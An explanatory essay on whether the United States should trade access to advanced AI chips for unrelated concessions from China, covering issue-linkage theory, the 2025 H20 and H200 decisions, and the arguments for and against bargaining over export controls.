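# Trading access to AI chips for unrelated diplomatic concessions

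## What issue linkage is, and how chip access became negotiable

Companies and governments use advanced AI chips to train and run large artificial intelligence systems. The United States restricts who may buy these chips. Since 2025 it has bargained with China over access to them, in the same talks that dealt with tariffs and rare earths, which are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. The United States could also ask for other concessions, such as farm purchases or restraint over Taiwan. Or it could refuse to bargain over chips, or release them only in return for limits on dangerous AI. Political scientists and economists have studied such choices for decades under the name of issue linkage.

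Issue linkage means making agreement on one matter depend on what the parties agree or do on another. Arthur Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) defines it from the position of a single state, which makes its conduct on one issue depend on how another state behaves in a different area. In chip negotiations, one side offers chip access, which is permission to buy or remotely use advanced AI chips that fall under an export control. A chip concession is a decision, made during a negotiation, to loosen the controls or not to tighten them. A decision not to tighten them counts because the other side may value it as much as a licence. The United States effectively paused every export control action that could affect China after US–Chinese talks at Busan in October 2025, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),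 a Washington think tank.

### Kinds of linkage

Linkage is usually called substantive when the linked matters are related and tactical when they are not. These terms go back to Ernst Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980), which explains linkage by changes in what governments know and want. These changes lead governments to redraw the boundaries of an "issue" and combine matters they had treated separately.

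In a tactical linkage, the issues are connected only by the bargaining advantage of tying them together. Musgrave (2010) gives a clear example in *Entangling Alliances*. Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States. He and his adviser Henry Kissinger succeeded by tying textiles to an unrelated issue, the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces still occupied. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American textile industry, and Washington had similar leverage over them, yet Nixon and Kissinger refused to link trade with security there. Musgrave complains that early theorists, including Haas, assumed that linked issues had to be connected in some way. That seems harsh on Haas, since the tactical category allows for unrelated issues, but the Okinawa bargain does show that a connection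 is not necessary.

Substantive linkage ties together matters that bear on the same problem, such as trade and pollution. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) describes a model by the economist Brian Copeland in which a country that exports pollution-intensive goods secures a binding commitment to free trade before negotiating over global pollution. Free trade indirectly commits that country to pollute more, which strengthens its position in the second negotiation. The tariff and the emissions limit affect each other whether or not diplomats discuss them together. Chip access and limits on AI are related in a similar way, since developers use the chips to build the systems that the limits would cover. A swap of chips for rare earths is harder to classify. The two are loosely related because chipmakers need rare earths, but that connection has nothing to do with the dangers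 of AI.

Either sort of linkage can produce a package deal, an agreement that settles several issues at once so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. Musgrave gives an example with a president, a Congress and a foreign government, in which Congress and the foreign government can each veto a change. There are two policies, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants 0 on both, Congress wants 1 on both, and the president wants ½ on both. The first policy now stands at ¾ and the second at ¼. If the president proposes moving only the first to ½, Congress vetoes it. If he proposes moving only the second to ½, the foreign government vetoes it. If he proposes both moves together, Congress and the foreign government each lose ¼ on one policy and gain ¼ on the other. Both accept because the model measures dissatisfaction as straight-line distance from a party's ideal point, and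 that distance falls from about 0.79 to about 0.71 for each of them. If dissatisfaction were the sum of the two gaps, it would not change. The package therefore works only if a large gap on one issue and a small gap on the other bother a party more than two medium gaps, or if the parties care about the two issues to different degrees.

Linkage can take the form of an offer or a threat, and the European Union's trade preferences for developing countries contain both. The offer, as Conconi explains, is that vulnerable countries can gain additional preferences if they ratify certain conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring. The threat is that the EU can withdraw preferences from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour. Stein uses simple two-player games to draw a related distinction between mutual linkage and linkage that is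 coerced or threat-induced. A chip licence can serve as a reward or a penalty, depending on what the buyer had come to expect. Granting one to a customer who never had chips is a reward, while refusing one to a customer who received chips last year is a penalty.

Linkages also differ in when they operate. Conconi uses a classification by the economist Giovanni Maggi. In negotiation linkage, governments settle several issues in a single bargain. In the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that led to the World Trade Organization, members had to accept most of the agreements as a package, including rules on investment and intellectual property that went well beyond tariffs. In enforcement linkage, governments punish a breach on one issue by acting on another. Suppose two countries have a trade agreement and a pollution agreement, and one of them exceeds its emissions limit. If the other responds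 by raising tariffs, that is enforcement linkage, even if the two agreements were negotiated separately. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) models this as a set of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating today but risks losing the other's cooperation tomorrow. When the punishments are linked, cheating in one game can end cooperation in another.

Maggi adds participation linkage, in which governments use one issue to draw others into an agreement on a different one. Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, cites the "Climate Club" that the economist William Nordhaus proposed, whose members would cut emissions and charge import duties on countries that stayed outside. A rule that only signatories of an AI agreement may buy advanced chips would have the same structure. (An AI agreement here means an international agreement that limits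 or monitors the development or use of dangerous AI.)

Ring-fencing, the opposite of linkage, means arranging negotiations so that trouble or trades on one issue do not spread to another. Vaaßen uses the word for separate agreements on single issues, and describes a model in which a country with two such agreements can leave the one that has gone badly and keep the other, which a pooled agreement would not allow. Vaaßen also reports, following Maggi, that governments keep issues apart far more often than they pool them, although most of the theoretical literature favours pooling.

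### How US chip controls work

An export control is a rule against selling listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) provides the authority for controls on chips. The Department of Commerce administers the act through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules and decides on licences.

The current chip controls date from October 2022, when BIS restricted the sale to China of high-performance computing chips, other advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them. It refined and expanded the rules in 2023 and 2024. BIS also restricts sales to specific customers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American firms may not ship controlled goods without a licence. By CSIS's count, BIS added about 10 Chinese companies a year to the list between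 2014 and 2018, about 50 a year between 2019 and 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024.

Factories abroad make most advanced chips, so these rules would do little if they stopped at the American border. BIS extends its reach through foreign direct product rules, which put an item made in another country under US jurisdiction if its production involved certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS used the same reasoning to claim authority over the Dutch firm ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls.

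An exporter who wants to ship a controlled chip applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, attach conditions, refuse it or leave the application pending. CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026 and found that 56 per cent faced average review times of more than 180 days, and that a third reported waits of more than 300 days. The survey shows that licences can become much harder to get while the published rules stay the same, though it does not show that anyone caused the delays on purpose.

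A president can change export controls quickly because BIS is part of the executive branch. Musgrave points out that Congress can block a foreign bargain by rejecting a treaty or denying funds, but a licence requires no treaty and usually no new money. The quickest instrument is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. In 2025 the Trump administration used such letters to restrict exports of chip-design software, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. It also suspended licences it had already issued for machine tools and aviation equipment. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies, then suspended that rule for a year within about two months. By comparison, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty governments agree on common lists of sensitive goods,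 takes three years on average to produce a new or revised control, and any member can block a proposal, as Russia has done.

The law does set limits. CSIS reads ECRA and its predecessors as confining controls to genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy objectives such as human rights. The act also bars the government from charging for the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But these limits may not bind tightly. In 2025 the administration used letters to restrict several products, including ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear relevance to national security. A president who can quickly grant a licence without asking Congress can also revoke it that way, which is a risk for anyone who bargains with Washington.

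### Why chips are worth bargaining over

Few firms can supply the most advanced AI chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures for both, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so a small number of governments can cut off a buyer who cannot get equal quality elsewhere. Demand is high enough that the US government has charged for permission to sell: in 2025 the Trump administration offered Nvidia and AMD licences to sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The chips also have both commercial and military uses. US officials argued for the 2022 controls on the grounds that China uses the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and logistics, and build autonomous military systems, but the same hardware runs ordinary commercial software. A buyer therefore wants the chips for economic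 reasons unrelated to the seller's security reasons for withholding them, which leaves room for a trade. This opportunity may not last. When the United States briefly cut off chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and it still treated the effort as urgent after the restriction ended.

### From security instrument to trade instrument

For most of their history, export controls lay outside trade policy. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025), in the online journal Just Security, lists their traditional purposes as keeping technology with military uses from strategic competitors, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, sanctioning foreign states, and denying governments the tools of surveillance and repression. Groups of supplier countries coordinated their control lists for nuclear, chemical and missile technology. The controls affected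 little ordinary commerce, so most trade officials could ignore them. International trade law also left room for them, since the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, as Conconi notes, lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests.

Just Security describes a gradual widening of American export controls and the reasons given for them. The first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, saying it was diverting American technology to Iran. The stated reason then shifted to the risk that Chinese intelligence services would plant back doors in Huawei's networks, and the controls grew until they restricted the company's business worldwide. The Biden administration first justified its chip controls as a response to China's military modernisation, and later also as a way to win a race in AI. Part of this was hard to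 avoid, since China had set out to break down the barriers between its civilian and defence industries, and controls aimed at one would also hit the other. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its partners restricted even luxury clothing and handbags to hurt Russian and Belarusian elites. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which capped the number of advanced chips that companies could export to particular countries and openly aimed to keep leading AI capacity in the United States. The second Trump administration soon announced that it would rescind the rule.

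The reasons for controls had multiplied by this point, but Washington still declined to negotiate them away. CSIS says that governments had changed controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. Henry Kissinger had offered the Soviet Union trade in return for restraint in the 1970s, but until 2025 American officials refused to bargain this way over controls that they defended on security grounds. Just Security singles out the ethane restriction as a telling example of the change, because ethane is widely available and has little military use. The United States restricted it to gain leverage over China, then lifted the restriction as part of a settlement. Washington also began using controls to raise money when it demanded 15 per cent of chip revenue.

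China had been developing similar tools. In 2010 it restricted rare earth exports to Japan during a political dispute. In 2020 it passed an export control law that resembled the American one, and in 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licenses to export several rare earths. Both governments had now shown that they would withhold goods the other's industries needed.

Just Security and CSIS are both wary of making chip controls negotiable, but they date the start of this change differently. CSIS starts with the Biden administration, and Just Security starts with the Huawei case. The earlier date explains more. Removing controls with narrow commercial effects offers the other side little in a negotiation. Once the chip controls had grown to affect whole industries, China had good reason to make concessions to have them removed, and allies who already suspected a commercial motive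 had less reason to believe that the controls were non-negotiable for security reasons. Just Security now asks American officials to separate foundational controls, which protect long-term security and should not be traded, from transactional controls, which exist to be traded away. This is difficult for advanced AI chips because they arguably belong in both groups.

Governments that control the supply of AI chips have three broad options. They can trade chip access for unrelated concessions, such as rare earths, farm purchases, investment or restraint over Taiwan. They can refuse to bargain over chip controls and change them only when the security risk changes. Or they can trade chip access only for limits on AI, so that anyone who wants the chips must accept restrictions on the chips' most dangerous uses.

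## The case for bundling chip access with trade and security bargains

Supporters of trading chip access for unrelated concessions point out that Washington and Beijing want different things. In July 2025 TechCentral published a Bloomberg report on what each might seek in a "grand bargain". Washington was likely to ask for large purchases of American goods, action against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a settlement over TikTok's American business, and assurances about rare earths. Beijing wanted an end to US tariffs, looser rules on investment and fewer export controls. When priorities differ this much, each government can trade something it values less for something it values more.

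Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied the economic theory of exchange to negotiations that link separate issues. They observed that most of the well-known linkages of their time came from states that dominated one area, or held a veto there, and wanted to extend that power to other areas. But they also saw that linking issues can serve both sides by letting governments complete more agreements. Such a trade needs no threat as long as each side prefers the whole package to no deal.

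Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose, like the terms, and analysed both adding and removing issues. Adding an issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that every party prefers to walking away. It can also give the stronger party a one-sided gain, or shrink the zone or eliminate it. For example, if two governments have almost settled a sale of soybeans and one insists on including the status of Taiwan, the sale may fail even though both wanted it. Sebenius therefore supports bundling only where the added issue brings the parties closer.

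Governments can also gain from disagreeing about the future. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, Sebenius (1992) notes that parties with different forecasts, attitudes to risk or degrees of patience may both benefit from agreements that depend on later events or change over time. If Washington expects Chinese firms to match an older Nvidia chip within two years, and Beijing expects them to take five, Washington will think it is giving up less than Beijing thinks it is getting.

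### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the United States can loosen its chip controls and China can guarantee a supply of rare earths. The figures are each government's gain or loss compared with no deal.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Looser chip controls | −4 | +7 |
| Secure rare-earth supply | +6 | −3 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 |
| Both together, if the chips' true security cost is 8 | −2 | +4 |

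Neither government would make its concession alone, because Washington would lose 4 by loosening chip controls and Beijing would lose 3 by guaranteeing rare earths. If they traded these concessions, the United States would gain 2 and China would gain 4. A third issue could even out the gains. If China also bought American farm goods, and this lost China 1 and gained the United States 1, each side would gain 3 overall.

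Adding the rows together assumes that the value of one part does not depend on the other. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) makes the same assumption in its model of linked agreements, but it may not hold for chips. If Beijing keeps exporting rare earths partly because it fears losing chip access, every chip already delivered weakens that fear and makes the American gain of 6 less secure.

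Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argues that exchanging economic resources for political concessions works only if both sides do better than they would by bargaining over the economic gains alone. To apply this test to the example, suppose Washington could charge China for chip access. At a price of 5, the United States would gain 1 and China would gain 2, so both would prefer the rare-earth package. At a price of 6.5, the United States would gain 2.5 and should sell access instead.

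The last row of the table changes only the harm the chips do to American security, from 4 to 8. The same deal now leaves the United States 2 worse off, while China still gains 4. The loss could go unnoticed at the time, because magnets can reach factories within weeks but it may take years to learn what Chinese developers and military planners did with the extra computing power.

### Leverage that loses its value

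A government that holds its chips back for a better offer may find that the buyer no longer needs them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument on 15 July 2025, when he defended sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports him saying that Washington would approve the sales if it judged that Huawei and other Chinese firms already had an equivalent, because refusing would then only hurt Nvidia and push customers towards other suppliers. Bessent feared that other countries would replace American chips with Chinese ones, creating a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

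Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research firm's analysis of the H20 decision, calls this a "sliding scale" policy because Washington would permit better chips as Chinese chips improved. The Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" policy had held China to a fixed level of performance, however far its own industry advanced. In the Bloomberg report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the new aim as staying "one step ahead of what they can build so they keep buying our chips".

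In support of this argument, Phil Kerpen, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, wrote in The Washington Times in May 2026 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero in 2025. He blamed American controls and China's retaliatory restrictions. His piece is advocacy, and China's restrictions weaken his case for selling now, since a chip concession is worth little if Beijing will not let its firms buy. Kerpen also reports Lutnick's testimony that no sales were yet final for the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip that Washington had cleared in January, and that Chinese policy was holding them up.

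Huawei had a good AI chip in 2025 but was not making enough of them for China, which is a good reason to doubt that American leverage was about to expire. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) told Lutnick that Nvidia could produce H20s on a scale that Chinese competitors could not match. Rhodium Group's figures support this. Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, and the higher estimates included parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million of its much more powerful Blackwell chips that year.

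Rhodium Group also finds a flaw in the sliding scale itself. If Washington loosens its controls whenever Chinese chips improve, supporting Huawei gets Beijing both a better domestic chip and an American concession. Chinese firms would buy from Nvidia and keep investing in a replacement.

Bessent's argument is also hard to reconcile with the trade he was defending. If Huawei's chips were equivalent and plentiful, China would have had little reason to give up anything for the H20. If China did value the H20 highly, that was probably because Huawei could not make enough chips, or because Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's software. The trade can still be defended, but only by arguing that the H20 was valuable to Chinese business and added little to Chinese power. That is a much more specific claim than "they already have one", and it depends heavily on how many chips are sold.

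### Making misconduct costly across issues

Supporters of bundling also say that separate negotiations let a rival keep the agreements it benefits from, break others, and face consequences only in the areas where it broke them. Henry Kissinger made this argument about the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

Enforcement linkage is meant to close that gap. In another invented example, China would gain 5 by cutting off rare earths during a political dispute. If the United States can retaliate only within the minerals trade, China would lose 3 and still come out ahead. If Washington also withdraws chip access worth 4 to China, the total loss rises to 7, which is more than China would gain. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* extends the idea to domestic politics. A president who has promised carmakers a steady supply of magnets would suffer politically at home for wrecking a deal with China, which makes his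 promise to China easier to believe. Lohmann also sets out conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and international issues separate.

Lutnick came close to this argument on 23 July 2025. *Lutnick: China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports him saying that the president had decided China could buy the H20 "if things are going well". This condition is a weak means of enforcement because Beijing cannot tell from it which conduct would make it lose access to the chips. Bessent hoped to discuss China's purchases of Iranian and Russian oil at the same talks, and a Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether those purchases counted.

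The threatened punishment also has to be believable. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) put Nvidia's sales in China at $17 billion in its latest financial year, 13 per cent of the total, and the company had estimated that the H20 curbs would cut its revenue by $15 billion. A president who stopped the sales again would give a very large American company strong reason to object. China can also use linkage against the United States, by withholding rare earths until Washington changes its chip controls.

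### How American officials defended the H20 trade

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with American limits. According to Rhodium Group, the chip had too little raw computing power to train large models well, but its memory made it very good at inference, which means running models that are already trained. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The administration said that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

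The US lifted its restriction on H20 chip sales to China after about three months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg TV on 15 July that the H20 had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two countries held trade talks in May and June. Asked whether this was a quid pro quo, he called it "part of a mosaic" and said, "They had things we wanted. We have things they wanted."

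Lutnick was blunter the same day, telling Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." In a CNBC interview transcribed by the technology site Wccftech, he said that the Biden administration had let China buy the chips, that his own administration then "held it up", and that it agreed to resume sales in the magnets deal. A week later he said that America would not sell China its best chips, just as China would not sell America its hypersonic missiles, so the question was where to draw the line. He called the H20's place relative to that line "nuanced". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, also described the decision to resume sales as part of the overall trade negotiation.

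Apart from rare earths, Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them (Fortune, 2025). In August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government part of their Chinese revenue, Bessent told Bloomberg that the arrangement was a "beta test" and asked why the government should not extend it to other industries, according to another Fortune report (2025).

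It is unclear whether the administration imposed the H20 controls as a bargaining tactic or as a security measure that officials later found useful to trade. In June Bessent told Congress that there was no quid pro quo and cited the new controls as evidence that Washington was tightening its policy. Rhodium Group points out that officials first described the ban as a bargaining chip in July. But it also notes that the April letter went out on the day the United States raised its tariffs on China to 125 per cent, and that the government had still not published a final rule.

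Either way, the deal falls short of the mutual gain that Tollison and Willett had in mind. At the start of 2025, Chinese firms could buy the H20 and American manufacturers could buy Chinese magnets. Each government then restricted what the other needed, and the bargain undid both restrictions. The deal left both sides better off than in that spring's crisis, but no better off than in January. It looks more like the other kind of linkage that Tollison and Willett described, in which states use their power in one area to gain leverage in another.

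### Can a government price a security risk?

Critics object that no quantity of magnets or soybeans can be weighed against a security risk. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) condemned the use of chip controls "as a bargaining chip". They quoted the legal purposes of the controls, which include restricting goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security. On a strict reading, whether a chip makes such a contribution does not depend on what China offers in return.

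Sebenius replies that negotiators constantly judge one package to be better than another, and they need not express that value in money. Analysts have applied formal versions of this method to the Panama Canal negotiations and to talks over military bases in the Philippines, both of which involved security. Refusing a trade is the same kind of judgement, since it implies that the risk outweighs whatever is on offer.

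A government that cannot put a figure on the risk can still work out how low the risk must be for the deal to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, let *p* be the probability that the chips reduce American security by 8 instead of 4. The expected loss is 4 + 4*p*. The rare earths are worth 6, so the deal makes sense only if *p* is below one half. Officials could disagree about the exact expected loss and still agree on whether the larger loss was more likely than not.

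The objection applies more strongly to how governments make their estimates. In June 2025 Bessent told Congress that the H20 was "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip". In July, when the administration had a greater need to defend selling the same chip, Sacks called it "heavily deprecated" and Lutnick ranked it as Nvidia's fourth-best. Officials also didn't address how many chips would be sold. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that a million H20s could "significantly narrow, if not overtake" the American lead in AI. Rhodium Group adds that rating the chip by its training performance misses its value for inference, which China needs to spread AI through its factories and logistics. Either point could raise the estimated harm from 4 to 8.

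The official who values the items being traded may also have different interests from the country. Musgrave argues that presidents link issues to maximise their own advantage, which need not be the nation's. The timing of a chip deal makes this worse, because the president who signs it can announce the rare earths at once, while a successor deals with the harm to security. Sebenius counts differences in patience as a source of gains from trade, but if a president is impatient only because his term is ending, he gains at the country's expense. An estimate made by officials outside the talks before bargaining began would be harder to distort.

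### Packages with many parts

Large packages take more work to conclude. Carraro and Marchiori note that the theory's pioneers (Tollison and Willett, and Sebenius) stressed that linkage raises transaction costs. Sebenius also warns of unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, and the amount of information negotiators need. Three issues can be paired in three ways, but the seven on Bloomberg's list of American and Chinese aims can be paired in 21, and a change to any one issue could upset the balance of the rest.

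Governments may also decline to link issues even when a linked agreement would leave them better off. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, countries must agree unanimously to negotiate two issues together, and each votes for this only if its worst result with linkage is better than its best result without. This test is hard to meet for a large group of countries, some of which can benefit from an agreement without joining it. It is easier for two governments that would be deadlocked without linkage, since they have less to lose by trying it.

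A package can also be small, and much of the difficulty of bundling comes from insisting on a single grand bargain. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) uses the term "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements span several areas. Without such a requirement, Washington and Beijing can exchange chips for magnets while they still disagree about TikTok.

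Keeping a package together is a separate problem, because one agency's action on one issue can put the others at risk, as happened in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the United States and China had accused each other of breaking the agreement reached in Geneva. Rhodium Group describes an administration without a well-coordinated technology policy, in which BIS kept drafting tougher controls while the White House eased others. When BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate American export controls, China responded by restricting licences for rare earths and magnets.

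Other countries can also disrupt a package deal. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, warned that allies would wonder why they should restrict their own exports to China when the United States was willing to trade its restrictions away.

Negotiators can guard against some of this by fixing the order in which each side delivers. Lutnick said in June 2025 that the United States would lift its countermeasures only once rare earths started to flow. But China can slow or stop rare earth shipments in any month, while chips already delivered stay in the buyer's data centre. A year after the H20 deal, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), Bessent was still telling his Chinese counterpart that Washington expected Beijing to "fully meet its commitments" on rare earths and farm goods. Releasing chips in small batches would limit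 the loss if China broke its side of the bargain, as would renting out remote access, which the provider can cut off.

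## The case for keeping chip controls out of all bargaining

Some critics of the 2025 chip deals object to exchanging chip access for any unrelated concession, however large. They hold that a government should change a security control only when the threat, the technology or the rival's conduct changes. CSIS attributes this rule to earlier American officials. Under it, Washington could still loosen controls if, for instance, Huawei could mass-produce a chip as good as Nvidia's H20. But it could not lift a ban on the H20 in return for magnets or soybean purchases, since neither makes the chip less useful to the Chinese military.

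### Who holds this position

Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks made this case most directly in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 27 July 2025. "Export controls are not bargaining chips," they wrote. The administration had restricted the H20 in April because, it said, the chip was helping China develop harmful AI. They argued that either this was true and the administration was now handing China dangerous chips, or it had restricted a major American company to gain leverage in tariff talks. They also cited June testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who said that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy interests and denied approving any to strengthen the US position in trade talks, though Lutnick and Bessent said otherwise a month later.

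Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, published a letter the next day from twenty former officials and policy experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. "This is not a question of trade," they wrote. "It is a question of national security." Most of the letter opposes the H20 sale on any terms. They argued that the chip was better at inference than the H100, which Washington already banned, that making it used up scarce production capacity, and that China's armed forces would end up using it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, objected specifically to bargaining, telling The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

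Other critics objected mainly to how little the United States got for the chips. In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Jeanne Shaheen complained that the administration had eased the controls "seemingly without securing anything in return", and listed critical minerals and fentanyl among the subjects on which it should have won concessions (Shaheen 2025). Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, called the decision to sell China the H200 "a disaster" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast from December 2025. *Business opportunity or security threat?*, an NPR report by Myre from November 2026, quotes him comparing chip sales to selling the Soviet Union rockets during the moon race. But his view is closer to Shaheen's than this language suggests. He also said on the podcast that he could understand trading the chips for rare earths or a Chinese commitment not to invade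 Taiwan, though he thought Beijing would never make that commitment.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to keep chips out of negotiations with China while bargaining over much else. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Harding and Smith (2026), in *The Trump–Xi Summit*, called tariff rates, visa procedures and farm purchases "all fair game". They would also consider offering China incentives to release political prisoners, and would threaten tariffs over China's support for Iran. But they opposed any "strategic concessions" in exchange for access to Chinese farm markets, and said China should not be "rewarded" with advanced chips after its companies had smuggled them.

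### Why a tradable control is less credible

A security control works better when other countries apply it too, but their companies often lose sales as a result. The Biden administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). To accept such a request, an allied government must believe that the goods are dangerous and that Washington will keep its own restrictions in place. If Washington then gives up a similar control in exchange for magnets, the ally has reason to doubt both. CSIS says allies fear being left "holding the bag" if the United States reverses course, and Krishnamoorthi and Meeks expected them to question American sincerity. Neither source names an ally that has dropped a control for this reason, so the damage remains a plausible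 prediction.

CSIS argues that foreign buyers will design American products out of their supply chains if Washington might cut them off without warning. In its survey of technology companies, 54 per cent said they had lost business because of licensing delays, although bargaining may not have caused those delays.

Trading controls for money also gives the government a reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, made this objection to the 15 per cent revenue share in August 2025 (Axios, 2025). Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) judged that the precedent mattered more than the chips, which were not cutting-edge. Analysts told Fortune that month that they expected the deal to be a one-off. But in December Trump allowed H200 sales in return for 25 per cent of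 the revenue, so the critics were right about the precedent.

It is harder to predict how courts would respond. Earlier on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, a federal prosecutor in Texas announced the interception of $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s. A defence lawyer in such a case could ask why the government treated a chip as too dangerous to export and then allowed its sale the same day, but that might not amount to a legal defence. The export control statute, as Krishnamoorthi and Meeks quote it, also allows controls that significantly further American foreign policy, and government lawyers could argue that securing rare earths does so.

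### What a rival learns from a trade

If Washington releases chips to end a dispute unrelated to chips, Beijing may learn that it can get chips by starting disputes. Suppose that China would lose 3 units of value in sales and goodwill by restricting rare earths, that chip access is worth 7 units to it, and that *q* is the probability that Washington will release chips to end the restriction. Beijing gains on average if 7*q* is greater than 3, so *q* must be above about 43 per cent. Beijing might put *q* at 10 per cent if Washington has never made such a trade, and so not restrict rare earths, but at 50 per cent if Washington made one last year, which would make the restriction worthwhile.

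The H20 episode fits this pattern fairly well. Looser chip controls had been among China's biggest requests for years, according to The Japan Times (2025). China got some relief three months after it answered American tariffs and the H20 ban with curbs on minerals and magnets. Rhodium Group called the reversal an "implicit acknowledgement" that Chinese coercion worked. The former officials warned on 28 July that the decision might embolden China to ask for more. The Congressional Research Service notes that by 10 August the press was reporting that Beijing wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips. But China had been asking for relief long before the H20 deal, so the timing does not prove that the deal encouraged the new request.

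The H200 decision fits less well. Alperovitch said that China was not asking for the chip and that it had not come up when Trump met Xi. He credited lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks had also noticed that the H20 reversal came within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump. If lobbying explains these decisions, Beijing may have learned that it could leave the lobbying to Nvidia.

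Bargaining can also stop a government from imposing new controls. BIS reportedly held back export control actions against China during the 2025 tariff talks, and according to CSIS, the Busan truce has had the same effect since October 2025. Harding and Smith think China encourages this by always keeping another high-level meeting on the calendar, so that American officials avoid anything that might spoil it. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by November, and a fourth meeting was possible in December. Controls that officials quietly drop do not appear in the text of a deal, so they are easy to overlook when assessing what the government gave up.

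### Chips cannot be recalled

Most of what China offers in these negotiations is a promise about future conduct, which it can break once the chips have arrived. The United States can also restore a tariff or reinstate a suspended rule, but it cannot take back delivered chips. Harding and Smith point out that both governments can reverse everything they agreed at Busan, and some measures expire or need renewal in late 2026. They report that China was on track with its soybean purchases in May, but that its action against fentanyl ingredients resembled steps it had taken and then reversed in 2024.

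Washington could still withhold the next shipment, but that threat weakens as China stockpiles chips. A model trained on those chips can also outlast them because it is easy to copy.

The location of the chips matters too. Alperovitch argues that Chinese agencies cannot put classified data on a public cloud in Malaysia, but can take chips from private companies in China and use them for military purposes. Remote access to chips abroad avoids much of this risk, although a customer may still keep a model it has already trained.

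The harm a delivered chip does depends on how quickly AI changes the balance of power. Smith and Burack (2025) say in another Heritage piece, *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, that controls were meant to prolong the American lead during a critical period of AI development and were never going to work perfectly forever. If that period lasts only a few years, China could get most of a chip's strategic benefit before the United States could respond to a broken promise. But if AI's military effects take decades to arrive, a chip delivered in 2026 will be obsolete long before then.

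Restrictions also have lasting effects. China's drive to replace American chip-design software continued after the brief cut-off of 2025 ended. Even a restriction that Washington imposes only to trade away can permanently strengthen Chinese suppliers. This weakens the case for using controls as leverage, although it also weakens the case for withholding chips.

### Were export controls ever bargaining chips?

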